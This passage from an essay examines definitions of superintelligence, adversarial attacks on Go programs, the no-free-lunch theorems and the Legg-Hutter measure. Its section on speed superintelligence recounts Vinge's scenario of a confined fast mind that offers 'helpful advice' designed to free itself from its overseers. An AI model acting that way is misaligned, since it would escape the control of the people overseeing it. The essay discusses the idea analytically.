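
Google DeepMind researchers proposed a much higher and more specific bar in *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026). They use "AGI" for a system at roughly the median human level on most cognitive tasks, and "ASI" (artificial superintelligence) for one that outperforms large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks and domains of human activity. They chose groups partly because a single ASI might consist of millions of copies working in parallel, and they wanted to avoid deciding where an individual ends and a collective begins.

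They define a group's performance as the best that a large, well-coordinated set of people, recruited from the whole human population, could achieve. If one person would do a task better than a crowd, that person is the standard. Ten thousand authors would probably write a terrible novel together, so in fiction the machine has to beat the best novelist.

Genewein and colleagues say an ASI should reliably outperform hypothetical groups of tens of thousands of experts who work on a single problem for ten years, using the technology and textbooks of 2010. They compare such a group to an entire specialised research field or a large corporation. The ASI should also work at least about ten times faster. For example, 20,000 experts would put in 200,000 years of labour over the decade, and the ASI would have to produce something better within about a year.

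People become more capable as their tools improve, so the standard in any comparison with humans keeps rising. An accountant with a spreadsheet, for example, outperforms the same accountant with a ledger. The 2010 date fixes the standard. If people could use any technology at all, they could build an ASI and have it do the task, so no machine could ever outperform them.

Michael Lorrey made a similar point in the 1998 Extropians discussion, in the selection of posts that opens with Finney (1998). He argued that people always consider themselves human, however far they have advanced, so they would never feel that they had reached the superhuman level. He concluded that the singularity "is ALWAYS in the future". Vinge agreed that a person who became greater than human would see something more like a horizon, but he thought the change would probably be as large as the difference between a chimpanzee,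 or a goldfish, and a human. Fixing a date answers Lorrey more directly, because a standard based on the experts of 2010 stays the same however much people change later.

The limits on numbers and time are also necessary, because experts who started in 2010 could invent things. The DeepMind paper judges, without proving it, that its hypothetical group could not build an ASI first and then use it. If that is wrong, the circularity returns. The judgment seems reasonable, though, since all the world's AI researchers and chipmakers took more than a decade from 2010 to produce today's systems.

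Nobody can run this comparison directly, because it would mean isolating 20,000 experts for ten years with old computers. The nearest substitute would be to test a machine on problems that large research fields had worked on without success for the ten years before 2010. If the machine solved many of these problems across many different fields, each in under a year, that would be strong evidence that it met the standard. Success in only one field would not be strong evidence, because the definition covers virtually all domains.

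Genewein and colleagues also consider a "human obsolescence" definition, under which a system counts as an ASI if it performs virtually the same alone as it does together with a large group of people. Suppose a machine designs a drug, and ten thousand pharmacologists then try to improve the design and can't. If the same happens for nearly every kind of task, the machine meets the definition because people have nothing left to add.

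They reject this definition for two reasons. First, the definition sets the bar higher, possibly much higher, because people who work with AI may keep adding something useful long after the AI has overtaken unaided experts. Second, it encourages a mistake about what "obsolete" means, because even if people could add no thinking of their own, someone would still have to use the system to produce things that people find worthwhile. The first reason is about convenience, since a definition can legitimately set a high bar. The second is a good warning about the name, but it is not an objection to comparing the machine alone with the machine and its human helpers.

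They admit that their line is somewhat arbitrary. A system that matched experts across a broad set of tasks, without exceeding them, would fall between their AGI and their ASI, but it would arguably also be a kind of superintelligence, since no person is an expert in everything. They can accept a rough boundary because they treat intelligence as a continuum, in the spirit of the Legg-Hutter measure, which averages an agent's performance over all computable tasks.

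### Learning instead of performing

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), a group that includes the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, would rather not aim at the human level. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, they argue that people only seem to be general thinkers because they can't perceive their own blind spots. Evolution made people good at tasks that mattered for survival. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the greatest chess player in history. Cheap programs play far better than he does, so in their view he is good at chess only compared with other humans, who are bad at it.

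They propose "superhuman adaptable intelligence", the ability to adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to adapt to useful tasks that humans can't do. They would measure it by how quickly a system acquires new skills. They argue that lists of human-level tests are a poor guide, because the list of possible skills is endless and a system can surpass human performance without imitating people.

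Suppose one program predicts the shapes of proteins better than any chemist but can never learn anything else, while a second knows nothing about proteins today but would overtake the chemists after a week of training. Which one counts as smarter depends on whether we measure present performance or adaptability. Adaptability matters more for a theory about progress, because research consists largely of problems that nobody has met before, and a fixed set of skills goes out of date.

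The proposal still depends on a human standard. To apply "exceed humans at any task humans can do", someone has to decide which humans to use and how to measure them. Goldfeder and colleagues also leave "useful" undefined, as they acknowledge, and they set no minimum speed. A system that needed a thousand years to learn surgery would have the right ability in principle but be of no interest. Their measure ranks systems by how fast they adapt, but nobody can use it to identify a superintelligence without first setting a threshold.

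The definitions compare as follows:

| Source | Which humans | Which tasks | How large a margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 1998 | The best human brains | Practically every field | Much smarter |
| Bostrom, 2014, quoted by Erler and Müller | "Humans" | Virtually all domains of interest | Greatly exceeds |
| Morris and colleagues, top level | Every individual | A wide range of tasks | Any |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Any individual | Almost all prediction and steering with room to improve | Much more capable |
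| Statement on Superintelligence | "All humans" | Essentially all cognitive tasks | Significant |
| U.S. Senate bill, 2025 | Unspecified | Most domains or tasks | None, since matching is enough |
| Sanders and Casar, first test | Unspecified | A broad range | None, since matching is enough |
| Genewein and colleagues | Tens of thousands of experts with 2010 technology | Virtually all | Reliably better, and about ten times faster |
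| Goldfeder and colleagues | Unspecified | Anything people can do, and useful things they can't, after learning | Any |

### Chess engines and Go programs

A chess engine is the easiest case, because every definition in the table excludes it as too narrow. Bostrom allows for "domain-specific" superintelligences, and Erler and Müller include in that class both Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and AlphaZero, which plays Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi. Narrowness comes in degrees, and they call Deep Blue the narrower of the two. But a chess engine could improve forever without discovering a new drug or designing a better computer, so beating humans by a huge margin at one task doesn't support Vinge's argument.

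A Go program can outplay the best professionals and still lose to much weaker players. By the early 2020s, KataGo played well above the level of the best professionals. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent that won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, though human amateurs could easily beat that opponent. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, then used the same unusual strategy to win 14 of 15 games against KataGo without a computer's help during play. Tseng and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. Some stopped known attacks, but none withstood newly trained attackers.

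KataGo is better than every champion, but it loses to people any champion would easily beat. Whether it "outperforms all humans" depends on whether we judge it by its typical game or its worst one, and few definitions of superintelligence specify which. Genewein and colleagues come closest, requiring that an ASI "reliably" outperform its human rivals.

For Vinge's purposes, a system's typical performance seems more relevant than its worst. A machine with a glaring weakness could still make discoveries very quickly, as long as the weakness didn't affect its research. Isaac Newton, for example, lost a fortune in a stock-market bubble, but his physics didn't suffer. The worst performance is more relevant to whether people could resist such a machine. KataGo is mildly encouraging here, because it shows that a system can be far better than people on average without being better in every situation,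 even within one game.

### Companies and markets

In the 1998 discussion, Damien Sullivan argued that superintelligences already existed. He had heard that no one person can fully understand a Boeing 747, or even Excel, yet companies produce both. A human chief executive makes the decisions, but they rest on more processing than one brain could do. Sullivan described the market economy as an ocean of minds that exchange thoughts and desires through language, writing and prices. Large structures form in it when a task requires them, such as sending people to the Moon, and dissolve afterwards. He wrote that, as far as superhuman accomplishments were concerned, the singularity had already happened or was still under way.

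In the same discussion, Vinge recalled speaking at an artificial intelligence conference in 1982, where someone in the audience said that this version of the singularity had happened centuries ago.

Some definitions have trouble excluding companies. An aircraft manufacturer is much better at building aircraft than the best individual engineer. It would fail Bostrom's test mainly because the test requires superiority in "practically every field", and companies are slow in conversation and don't write good poems. A company may also not be an "intellect", but that depends on what an intellect is, and Bostrom deliberately left open what a superintelligence is made of. The DeepMind definition excludes companies much more neatly, because a large company is an example of the human standard that a superintelligence must surpass.

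A company divides understanding among people without going beyond what people can understand, so Sullivan's examples do not show that companies are superhuman in the sense Vinge needs. Nobody understands the whole of a 747, but someone understands each part, and an engineer who moves from the wings to the engines can learn the new job. Vinge predicted progress that is qualitatively harder to follow, and companies have not produced it in the centuries they have existed.

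Sullivan's argument does succeed against a weaker idea, that a mind becomes superhuman as soon as it makes something no individual could make or fully grasp. By that standard, the change happened long ago. He also doubted that linking brains directly would alter much above the level of the individual. He thought it would be revolutionary for the people involved, but would make what companies already do more efficient rather than different in kind. This may underrate efficiency, since a large enough gain in speed and coordination could matter a great deal. But his argument does put the burden of proof on anyone who expects better connections alone to produce a new kind of mind.

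### A person with a computer

Vinge thought that the first superhuman mind might be a person closely linked to a computer, so it matters when such a pair would count as smarter than human. In what he called a crude model, Sullivan described an unaided brain as thinking up, evaluating and remembering scenarios. Paper takes over some of the remembering, which frees the brain for ideas and criticism. A computer evaluates scenarios too complex for the brain, with superhuman speed and accuracy, while the person comes up with the ideas. Sullivan noted that chip designers already used each generation of chips to help design the next.

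If every such improvement counts, people became superhuman when they learned to write. Erler and Müller describe a common distinction that would avoid that conclusion. An enhancement changes how a person's own mind or body functions, whereas a tool only helps the person get a result. A calculator, for example, does the multiplication for its users without making them better at it. Erler and Müller use "intellectual augmentation" as a broader term that covers both enhancements and aids that only improve a person's mental performance. They also mention that the distinction is challenged by the extended mind thesis, which holds that the things a person thinks with can be part of that person's mind.

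The comparison behind the "human obsolescence" definition is more useful here than an argument about where the mind ends. It looks at how well the person does alone, how well the machine does alone, and how well they do together. Someone who copies moves from a chess engine plays superhuman chess, but the engine would do as well without them, so the ability belongs to the engine. If the pair does far better than either does alone, there is a real case that the computer has amplified a human intellect. Whether the result is superhuman then depends on the standard. A scientist with today's software may outperform any scientist of 2010 at many tasks and still produce far less than 20,000 of them combined.

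### What Vinge's argument needs

Vinge's 1993 argument about faster progress requires minds that can take over invention, including the invention of better minds. They would have to excel at science and engineering, but they could lack social skills. Since people already do research in groups, the natural standard is a whole research community. A machine slightly better than the best living physicist would be one more great physicist, and the many great physicists so far have not brought about a singularity. But a million copies of that machine might together outdo the whole field, so a definition that compares a machine with individual people can also be enough if many copies can be run.

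By this test, the definition by Genewein and colleagues is more than strong enough for the argument, because it covers virtually every domain. Bostrom's 1998 definition and Yudkowsky and Soares's are probably strong enough too, since a mind much better than the best scientists could contribute things that they can't. Superhuman adaptable intelligence would also be enough if the learning were fast, because research is one of the tasks people can do. The standards in the American bills are too low, because machines that merely matched people would not be greater minds, though they would add a great many workers to the economy, perhaps very fast ones.

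The "human obsolescence" definition comes closest to Vinge's starting point, that people would no longer supply the creative impetus. But it is stricter than his argument requires, since the argument would still hold if machines drove nearly all progress and people contributed a few per cent of the ideas.

None of the definitions guarantees the second claim of 1998, that progress will become qualitatively harder to understand. They all concern what a mind can achieve or learn to achieve, and people can often understand an achievement they couldn't have produced. Most people need some time to find two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051, but anyone given 83 and 97 can check the answer in a minute. A machine might outperform 20,000 experts at finding new science and then explain it so clearly that a good student could learn it. Such a machine would be a superintelligence by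 the strictest numerical standard anyone has proposed, and Vinge's second claim would still be false.

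## Whether intelligence has a single scale

The phrase "far above human" suggests that intelligence has a scale, as temperature does. One objection to Vinge's idea is that intelligence has no such scale. If nobody can rank minds by intelligence, "smarter than human" may not mean anything definite, however impressive machines become.

### Kelly's objection

Kevin Kelly, who had interviewed Vinge in the 1990s, published *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* on his website, The Technium, in 2017. The essay argues that intelligence has many dimensions and that "smarter than humans" is therefore "a meaningless concept".

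Kelly suggested trying to rank a gorilla, an octopus, a parrot and a squirrel by intelligence. Zoologists have found differences in how animals think, but no measurement that would put them in order. By Kelly's account, a squirrel can remember the exact location of several thousand acorns for years, which no person could do, but is dim in most other ways. Kelly compared the mistake of ranking minds on a single scale to the old picture of evolution as a ladder with people at the top. Every species alive today has an equally long line of ancestors, so cockroaches are as evolved as we are. Kelly expected AI to produce many new kinds of mind rather than a higher one, and likened this to the Cambrian explosion, as Vinge had done in 2010.

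Kelly also doubted that any single machine would outdo people at everything. He argued that engineers have to make trade-offs, so a mind that does everything will do each thing less well than a specialist, as a Swiss Army knife does. Some machines can outrun or outlift any person, but no single machine beats an average person at every physical task.

Some minds can be smarter than others even though, as Kelly rightly says, minds have no complete ranking from lowest to highest. Athletic ability has no single scale either. People can disagree about whether a marathon runner is a better athlete than a weightlifter and still know that an Olympic decathlete is a better athlete than a toddler.

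The point about trade-offs holds only when resources are fixed. A modern laptop outperforms a 1980s word processor, calculator and games console at their own jobs because it has vastly more computing power. A mind with enough extra resources could likewise outperform people at many tasks, even if a specialist with the same resources would outperform it at each one.

### Strange minds and Chollet's definition

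The philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel give the objection a more careful form in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026). They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. They then imagine someone who lists every type of mental task, gives each a weight, tests a system on all of them and combines the results into a single score, such as 3.56. Another list with different weights would be about as plausible but would give a very different score.

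Any list of abilities that people draw up to measure intelligence will probably favor people. We find language easy and abstract logic hard, and we can't detect electric fields in water or work out a hundred digits of pi in our heads. If dolphins tested intelligence by echolocation, we would score very low. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to be a "strange intelligence", which combines superhuman abilities with mistakes that few people would make.

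In a 2019 definition that Goldfeder and colleagues quote, the AI researcher François Chollet instead equates a system's intelligence with its "skill-acquisition efficiency" over a particular range of tasks, after allowing for what it knew at the start, how much experience it had and how hard it was to generalise from that experience. Suppose two programs become equally good at a new card game, one after 50 games and the other after 5 million. The first seems much more intelligent, unless its programmers had built in a strategy for a very similar game, in which case it may have learned almost nothing.

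On Chollet's account, we can compare the intelligence of two systems only after specifying the tasks and allowing for prior knowledge and practice. Chollet accepts that even human intelligence is general only in a limited sense. This rules out an all-purpose score, but once the tasks are fixed, the definition still gives a fair basis for calling some systems more intelligent than others.

### Why IQ can't supply the scale

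An IQ score is a rank within a population, though people often treat IQ as a single scale of intelligence and speculate about machines with an IQ of 1,000. Psychologists give a test to a large sample of people, put the results in order and convert each position into a score on a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 15. Someone who scores 130 is two standard deviations above the mean and did better than about 98 per cent of people. That doesn't make them 30 per cent more intelligent than average, because the test has no unit for an amount of intelligence.

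The size of the population also limits how high a rank can go. On a perfect bell curve, the rarest of about 8 billion people would be about 6.3 standard deviations above the mean, which is an IQ near 195. About one person in 76 billion would have an IQ of 200. An IQ of 1,000 would be 60 standard deviations above the mean, and fewer than one person in 10^783 would have it. The observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms, so no possible population could be large enough to give that score a meaning.

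IQ scores record only the order in which people rank, so they don't show how far ahead the top scorer is. A motorcycle would come first in a marathon, and so would the fastest runner if no motorcycle entered. Only their finishing times would show how much faster the motorcycle is.

A second problem with giving IQ tests to machines is that the scores may not predict their other abilities. A few puzzles can predict a good deal about a person because people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, pointed out that IQ testing relies on the assumption that the person taking the test is not just a collection of special-purpose programs for answering IQ questions. This is a safe assumption about people, but a machine of that kind might get a respectable score and be nearly useless at anything else. Language models can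 already score above the human average, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that the link between such puzzles and wider ability holds, at best, only in humans.

### Ranking without a scale

Two minds can sometimes be easy to compare even when no general scale exists. Suppose a person scores 90 on each of three tasks, while a machine scores 99, 99 and 60. The machine is better at two tasks and the person at the third. To say which is smarter overall, we need some way to combine the scores, and the answer depends on which way we choose:

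| Method | Person | Machine | Who comes out ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average with equal weights | 90 | 86 | Person |
| Average with weights of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1 | 90 | 95.1 | Machine |
| Worst score | 90 | 60 | Person |
| Largest shortfall behind the other | 9 | 30 | Person |

If the first two tasks have equal weights, the machine has the higher average whenever the third task counts for less than about 23 per cent of the total. We can't work out from the scores how much the third task should count.

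Economists face a similar problem when they compare actions whose results depend on an unknown state of the world. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, explain that decision theorists first discard any "dominated" action, one that never does better than some alternative and does worse in at least one state. Nearly everyone accepts this step. They then choose among the remaining actions, using one of several reasonable rules, none of which is the single best. The rows of the table correspond to some of these rules, with tasks in place of states of the world.

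Suppose the machine improves and scores 99, 99 and 91. It now dominates the person, because it is better at all three tasks. Its lead in the weighted average is 9 times the first weight, plus 9 times the second, plus 1 times the third, which is positive as long as no weight is negative and the weights add up to 1. The machine is also ahead on the worst score and the largest shortfall. We don't need to know how much each task matters. We don't need comparable units either, because a lead at chess or translation is still a lead however we score the task.

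On some tasks, greater intelligence gives no advantage beyond a certain point, so it makes sense to allow ties. Noughts and crosses is one such task, and Dominitz and Manski discuss a more serious case, surveys that many people refuse to answer. Suppose 40 per cent refuse, and half of those who answer have some illness. Anywhere from none to all of those who refused may have it too, so the true share could be anywhere from 30 to 70 per cent. Even a very intelligent analyst could not narrow that range without new information or an assumption about the people who refused.

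Dominance gets harder to achieve as the list of tasks grows, which is why most definitions of superintelligence require it only on "virtually all" tasks. The comparison then depends on how the tasks are weighted again, but much less than before. If a machine beats people by 10 points at 999 tasks and loses by 90 points at one, its weighted average is higher unless that one task carries a tenth or more of the total weight. Someone could give one task in a thousand that much weight, but would need a very good reason.

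### The no-free-lunch theorems

The "no free lunch" theorems, a group of mathematical results from the 1990s, may seem to rule out a mind that is better in general. In one of them, the physicist and computer scientist David Wolpert proved that every learning method gets 50 per cent of unseen cases right on average across all possible yes-or-no problems.

For example, if you have four mushrooms and know which of the first three are poisonous, only two of the 16 ways to label all four as poisonous or safe agree with what you know. The fourth mushroom is poisonous in one and safe in the other. If both labelings count equally, no method of guessing does better on average than a coin flip. This is true even if the fourth mushroom looks exactly like the poisonous ones, because counting the labelings equally ignores any link between looks and poison.

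Goldfeder and colleagues use the theorems to argue against any definition of intelligence that covers every possible task. They also argue that a system that spreads finite energy over infinitely many tasks has, in the limit, none for each. That is a fair objection to the idea of a machine that excels at everything computable, but most definitions of superintelligence cover only the tasks that people do or care about.

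The theorems show that no learner can succeed without some assumption about the world, and that whatever a learner assumes, it will fail in some possible worlds, but they don't show that all learners are equally good in our world. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) makes the difference precise with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given piece of data. A trillion zeros have low complexity because a short program can print them. A long record of coin tosses almost always has high complexity because no program much shorter than the record can reproduce it.

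If every string of bits is equally likely, at most one string in about 500,000 can be shortened by 20 bits or more. So the theorems average over data that are nearly all noise, from which nobody can learn anything. Real data are very different. Goldblum and colleagues used trained neural networks to compress the labels in a range of real datasets, including standard image collections, and in most cases the labels took up far less space than random ones could have. They could therefore reject, with extremely high confidence, the idea that these labels came from the uniform distribution the theorems assume.

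Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, give the exact condition for a related theorem about methods that search for the best solution to a problem. All such methods do equally well on a finite set of equally likely problems only if the set also contains every rearrangement of each problem. If each problem is to find the highest point in a landscape, for example, a set that contains a smooth hill must also contain every version of that hill with its heights shuffled. Igel and Toussaint conclude that the problems people meet in practice are unlikely to form such a set.

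In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), Wolpert warns against reading the theorems as advocating a uniform distribution over problems, which is only a tool for proving other results. But *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) quotes an earlier paper in which Wolpert defends a special status for the uniform distribution. Wolpert argued there that, for any two methods, as many distributions favour one as favour the other, so the uniform case is the average case. A more basic reply is to ask why we should assume any distribution over problems at all.

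The theorems apply to people as well as machines. By the average they use, a physicist learns no better than a fly. Anyone who thinks physicists learn better than flies has rejected that average as a measure of intelligence, and can't use it to show that no machine could be smarter than a physicist.

### The Legg-Hutter measure

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter offered the most ambitious reply to the objection when they defined a single scale for every possible agent. They collected many informal definitions of intelligence and condensed them into one, "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Then they turned it into a formula:

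Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

The symbols have these meanings:

- π is the agent. Mathematically, it is a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and chooses the next action, or gives the probability of each action.
- μ is an environment, such as a game or a maze. It responds to each action with something for the agent to observe and a number called a reward.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1.
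- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, or the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of program halves it, so simple environments count for much more than complicated ones.
- Σ is an instruction to add up the results for every environment that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
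- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's intelligence.

The weights keep the sum finite and also reward agents for preferring simple explanations, which Legg and Hutter regard as part of intelligence. For example, most people would continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also starts with 2, 4, 6 and 8, but its fifth term is 58. Both answers fit the evidence, but only the simpler one counts as correct on an IQ test.

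A toy version with three environments shows how the measure works. Suppose their shortest programs are 3, 5 and 10 bits long, so their weights are 1/8, 1/32 and 1/1,024, and the third environment is chess. A simple all-round learner scores 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1 in them, for a weighted total of about 0.119. A chess computer scores 0, 0 and 1, for a total of about 0.001. The full measure has infinitely many environments and much longer programs, but Legg and Hutter likewise rank Deep Blue below a very basic program that only keeps a table of which actions have brought rewards.

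The scale has a top, because no agent can have a higher Υ than AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier. AIXI considers every computable environment that fits what it has seen and gives more weight to the simpler ones. It looks ahead through all possible futures and takes the action with the highest expected reward. AIXI does not earn the most reward in every individual environment, as Genewein and colleagues point out, but it has the highest weighted average across them.

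Nobody can build AIXI or calculate anyone's exact score, because no program can find the shortest description of every environment. Legg and Hutter replied that a definition is not the same as a practical test. Mathematicians likewise define a random sequence as one with no regularities, though no finite set of tests can check for every regularity. Researchers can estimate Υ by trying an agent in a sample of environments, and they can write programs that approximate AIXI more closely as computers get faster. In the simplest of these programs, however, steady gains in intelligence need very rapidly growing amounts of computing power.

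### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program depends on the programming language or, in the theory, on the "reference machine". A program in one language will run in any other if you add a translator, so switching languages changes the length by no more than the length of the translator. In many uses that difference hardly matters. But the Legg-Hutter formula uses the length as an exponent, so a translator of only 100 bits can change an environment's weight by a factor of 2^100, or about 10^30.

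If the new language in the toy example has chess built in, chess now takes 1 bit, and the other two environments take 11 and 13. The all-round learner's score falls to about 0.05 and the chess computer's rises to 0.5, which reverses their ranking.

Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that an AIXI designed for one reference machine can score near zero on another. They constructed an environment in which this AIXI's first action leads to zero reward forever, while any other first action leads to full reward forever. Some reference machine gives this environment 99 per cent of the total weight. On that machine's scale, AIXI scores at most 0.01, and any agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.99. They also proved that, with a suitable machine, an agent that does nothing can score arbitrarily close to the maximum. They concluded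 that Legg-Hutter intelligence, a measure Hutter co-invented, is "entirely subjective".

Leike and Hutter proved that no agent dominates any other across all computable environments, because wherever two agents behave differently, someone can invent an environment that rewards one and punishes the other for that difference. For example, a flatworm would outperform Einstein in an environment that rewarded only flatworm behavior. The claim that one mind is better than another at everything can therefore be true only for a restricted set of environments.

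Defenders can reply that these reference machines are absurd. Legg and Hutter acknowledged in 2007 that changing the machine could change how agents rank, and they proposed allowing only simple machines. They expected that switching between simple machines would only slightly change the scores of highly intelligent agents. Leike and Hutter agreed that the machines in their own proofs were unnatural, but they had no general way to identify a natural one. Requiring a short translator to some standard machine doesn't solve the problem, because the standard machine must still be chosen.

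By 2026, Legg and Hutter, writing with Genewein and colleagues, had also conceded that the choice of machine may matter in practice. They suggest that anyone who finds "all computable tasks" too broad could limit the measure to tasks of current and future human interest, though a strict limit would invalidate many of AIXI's guarantees.

Dominitz and Manski object to the weights. They know of no serious reason to believe that simpler environments are more likely to be real, and they find the word "simple" too vague to justify the weighting. Goldblum's results give some reason to expect real data to be simpler than noise, but they fall far short of showing that each extra bit should halve an environment's weight.

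Legg and Hutter showed that a single scale for all minds can be defined without contradiction, which is more than Kelly allowed. But their scale is not unique, because someone has to choose the reference machine, just as someone has to choose the weights in the example of the person and the machine.

### Whether machine abilities rise together

The choice of weights matters less if abilities tend to rise together. If systems that were better at mathematics were nearly always better at law, cooking and chess too, almost any reasonable set of weights would rank them in the same order. So the strength of the objection depends partly on how closely abilities rise together in real systems.

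One method of comparing AI systems relies on this tendency. Developers measure progress with benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems, but old and new systems have often taken different tests. "Benchmark stitching", which Genewein and colleagues recommend for forecasting and credit to Ho and colleagues (2025), puts the systems on a common scale. It gives each system an ability rating and each benchmark a difficulty rating, and adjusts the ratings to fit the known results as closely as possible. If system B beats system A on an easy benchmark and system C beats B on a hard one, C will probably get a higher ability rating than A, even though A and C never took the same test. The research group Epoch AI uses this approach for its index of AI capabilities.

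A single index of intelligence is useful only to the extent that one underlying ability explains the test scores. A system that was superb at mathematics and hopeless with pictures would get a middling number that described neither ability well. Evidence that intelligence has one dimension comes from how well the index predicts results on tests that were not used to construct it. The existence of an index is not evidence, because the method would produce one even for this system.

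Research on learning methods gives some support to the idea of general ability. Goldblum and colleagues took tables of data on subjects such as airline delays and clicks on web pages, rearranged them as images and gave them to networks designed for photographs. The networks learned to make good predictions, though the data had no spatial structure. They also note that one type of network, the transformer, now handles many tasks that once needed separate specialised programs. These findings show that one way of learning can work in many fields, but not that a single trained system will be equally good in all of them.

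Trained systems are uneven, or "jagged". KataGo's defeats by amateurs show this within a single game. Chilson and Schwitzgebel give the example of image classifiers, programs that identify what is in a picture. They work well under a huge range of conditions, but a change too small for a person to notice can make them mislabel a picture. Later experiments suggest that the programs respond consistently to real features of the image that people can't see. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare the errors to optical illusions, which nobody takes as proof that people lack general intelligence. Genewein and colleagues also describe current AI as superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough to count as AGI, and expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks already.

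If intelligence has no single scale, a machine may not climb past the village idiot, the average adult and Einstein in turn, and it need not resemble any of them at any point. It could be far better than every physicist at algebra while still being worse than a child at tying shoelaces.

But unevenness does not prevent a machine from overtaking people. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think people will probably keep some advantages for as long as machines have a different architecture. They may be right, but unevenness alone does not imply it. A machine that scores 99, 99 and 60 on three tests could improve to 99.9, 99.9 and 95. It would still be weakest on the third test, but it would beat a person who scores 90 on all three.

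A developer could also combine specialists. If three programs are each excellent at one task and useless at the other two, adding a fourth that sends each problem to the right program produces a system that is excellent at all three. This works only if choosing the right specialist is fairly easy, and Goldblum and colleagues have some evidence that it can be. They found that a system that tests many learning methods on part of the data and keeps the best one loses little by considering so many. Kelly's remark that no single machine beats us at everything therefore matters less for intelligence than for physical abilities, since programs can share a computer without interfering with each other, while attaching a crane to a racing car makes both worse.

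### What survives the objection

The objection defeats some ways of talking about superintelligence. Nobody has given a meaning to "twice as smart as a human" or "a thousand times more intelligent", which would require a scale with a zero and equal units, like length. Graphs that show intelligence growing exponentially have the same fault. As Chilson and Schwitzgebel observe, the vertical axis has to measure something before the graph can show intelligence growing. This is a problem for any version of the intelligence explosion that relies on repeated doublings of general intelligence, and it is separate from Thorstad's doubts about whether such growth would happen.

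The objection does not refute the claim that a machine could be far better than people at every, or nearly every, task on a long list. Each task can have its own measure of "far better", such as the time a machine needs to prove a theorem or the share of its drug candidates that work, and the claim does not require combining these measures. The philosopher David Chalmers avoids the problem similarly, by arguing about particular abilities rather than intelligence in general.

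Vinge's argument about progress requires machines to surpass humans only in science and engineering. A machine that did so could take over invention even if critics reasonably denied that it was smarter than a human overall.

Kelly's conclusion is closer to Vinge's than it first appears. He predicted minds that would be outside our experience but not necessarily "above" us. Vinge's second claim, that progress would become harder for people to understand, depends at least as much on how much such minds differ from ours as on how far they exceed us. A strange mind that was only moderately better at science could be harder to follow than a brilliant one that thought exactly as we do.

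## Faster minds and better minds

Vinge contrasted strong superhumanity with a weak form, in which a mind thinks as people do but much faster. A strongly superhuman mind is better in some way that extra speed would not provide.

### A million times human speed

Vinge introduced the weak form in 1993 while arguing that nobody could safely confine a superhuman machine. He asked his readers to imagine being locked in a house, with limited contact with masters who thought a million times more slowly. Over some years of their own time, the prisoners would surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set them free.

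At a million times human speed, one day outside lasts about 2,700 years inside, and one second lasts eleven and a half days. The prisoners would have plenty of time to think but little information to work with. They could plan for ten years in just over five minutes of the masters' time, in which a master could speak about 800 words.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) also considers a speed-up of ten thousand. At that speed, an emulation (a working copy of a human brain in software) could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. The arithmetic is right, since four hours would feel like about four and a half years. His description of a friend's teacup sinking towards the carpet over several hours is less exact, because a cup dropped from one metre lands in 0.45 seconds, which would feel like an hour and a quarter.

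Physics seems to allow such speeds. Bostrom notes that neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while a modern processor runs at about 2 billion cycles a second. Nerve signals travel at up to 120 metres a second, and light travels 2.5 million times faster. Parts much faster than the brain's therefore exist, but these figures don't show how to build a mind from them. The brain makes up for its slow parts by doing a vast amount of work in parallel.

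The rest of the world would not speed up along with a faster mind. Light takes about 0.07 seconds to reach the far side of the Earth. To a mind running a million times faster than a human's, that would feel like more than 18 hours, about as long as the trip takes by plane. Bostrom suggests that fast minds with a lot to discuss would move into the same building. Max More, one of the 1998 commenters, pointed out that they would also have to run experiments, wait for the results and get slower minds to cooperate.

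Vinge expected a weakly superhuman mind to "burn out" within a few weeks of outside time. At a million times human speed, three weeks would be more than 57,000 years for that mind. But elsewhere in the same paper, he writes that a mind that never grew would resemble a tape loop more than a person after a few thousand years, which would pass in a day or two at that speed. Bostrom has a similar worry about emulations. A brain with a fixed number of neurons must eventually forget one thing for each new thing it learns, though engineers might design an artificial mind without this limit.

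### A dog's mind at high speed

Vinge asked whether a speeded-up dog would reach a human insight in a thousand years of "doggy living." At a million times normal speed, those years would take less than nine hours, but nobody expects the dog to understand prime numbers by the end of them.

Several steps lead from the dog to strong superhumanity:

1. A dog's mind would never reach human insights, however fast or long it ran.
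2. Therefore speed cannot remove every difference between minds.
3. Some possible mind stands to people as people stand to dogs.
4. Therefore that mind would have insights that a human mind would never reach, however fast or long it ran.

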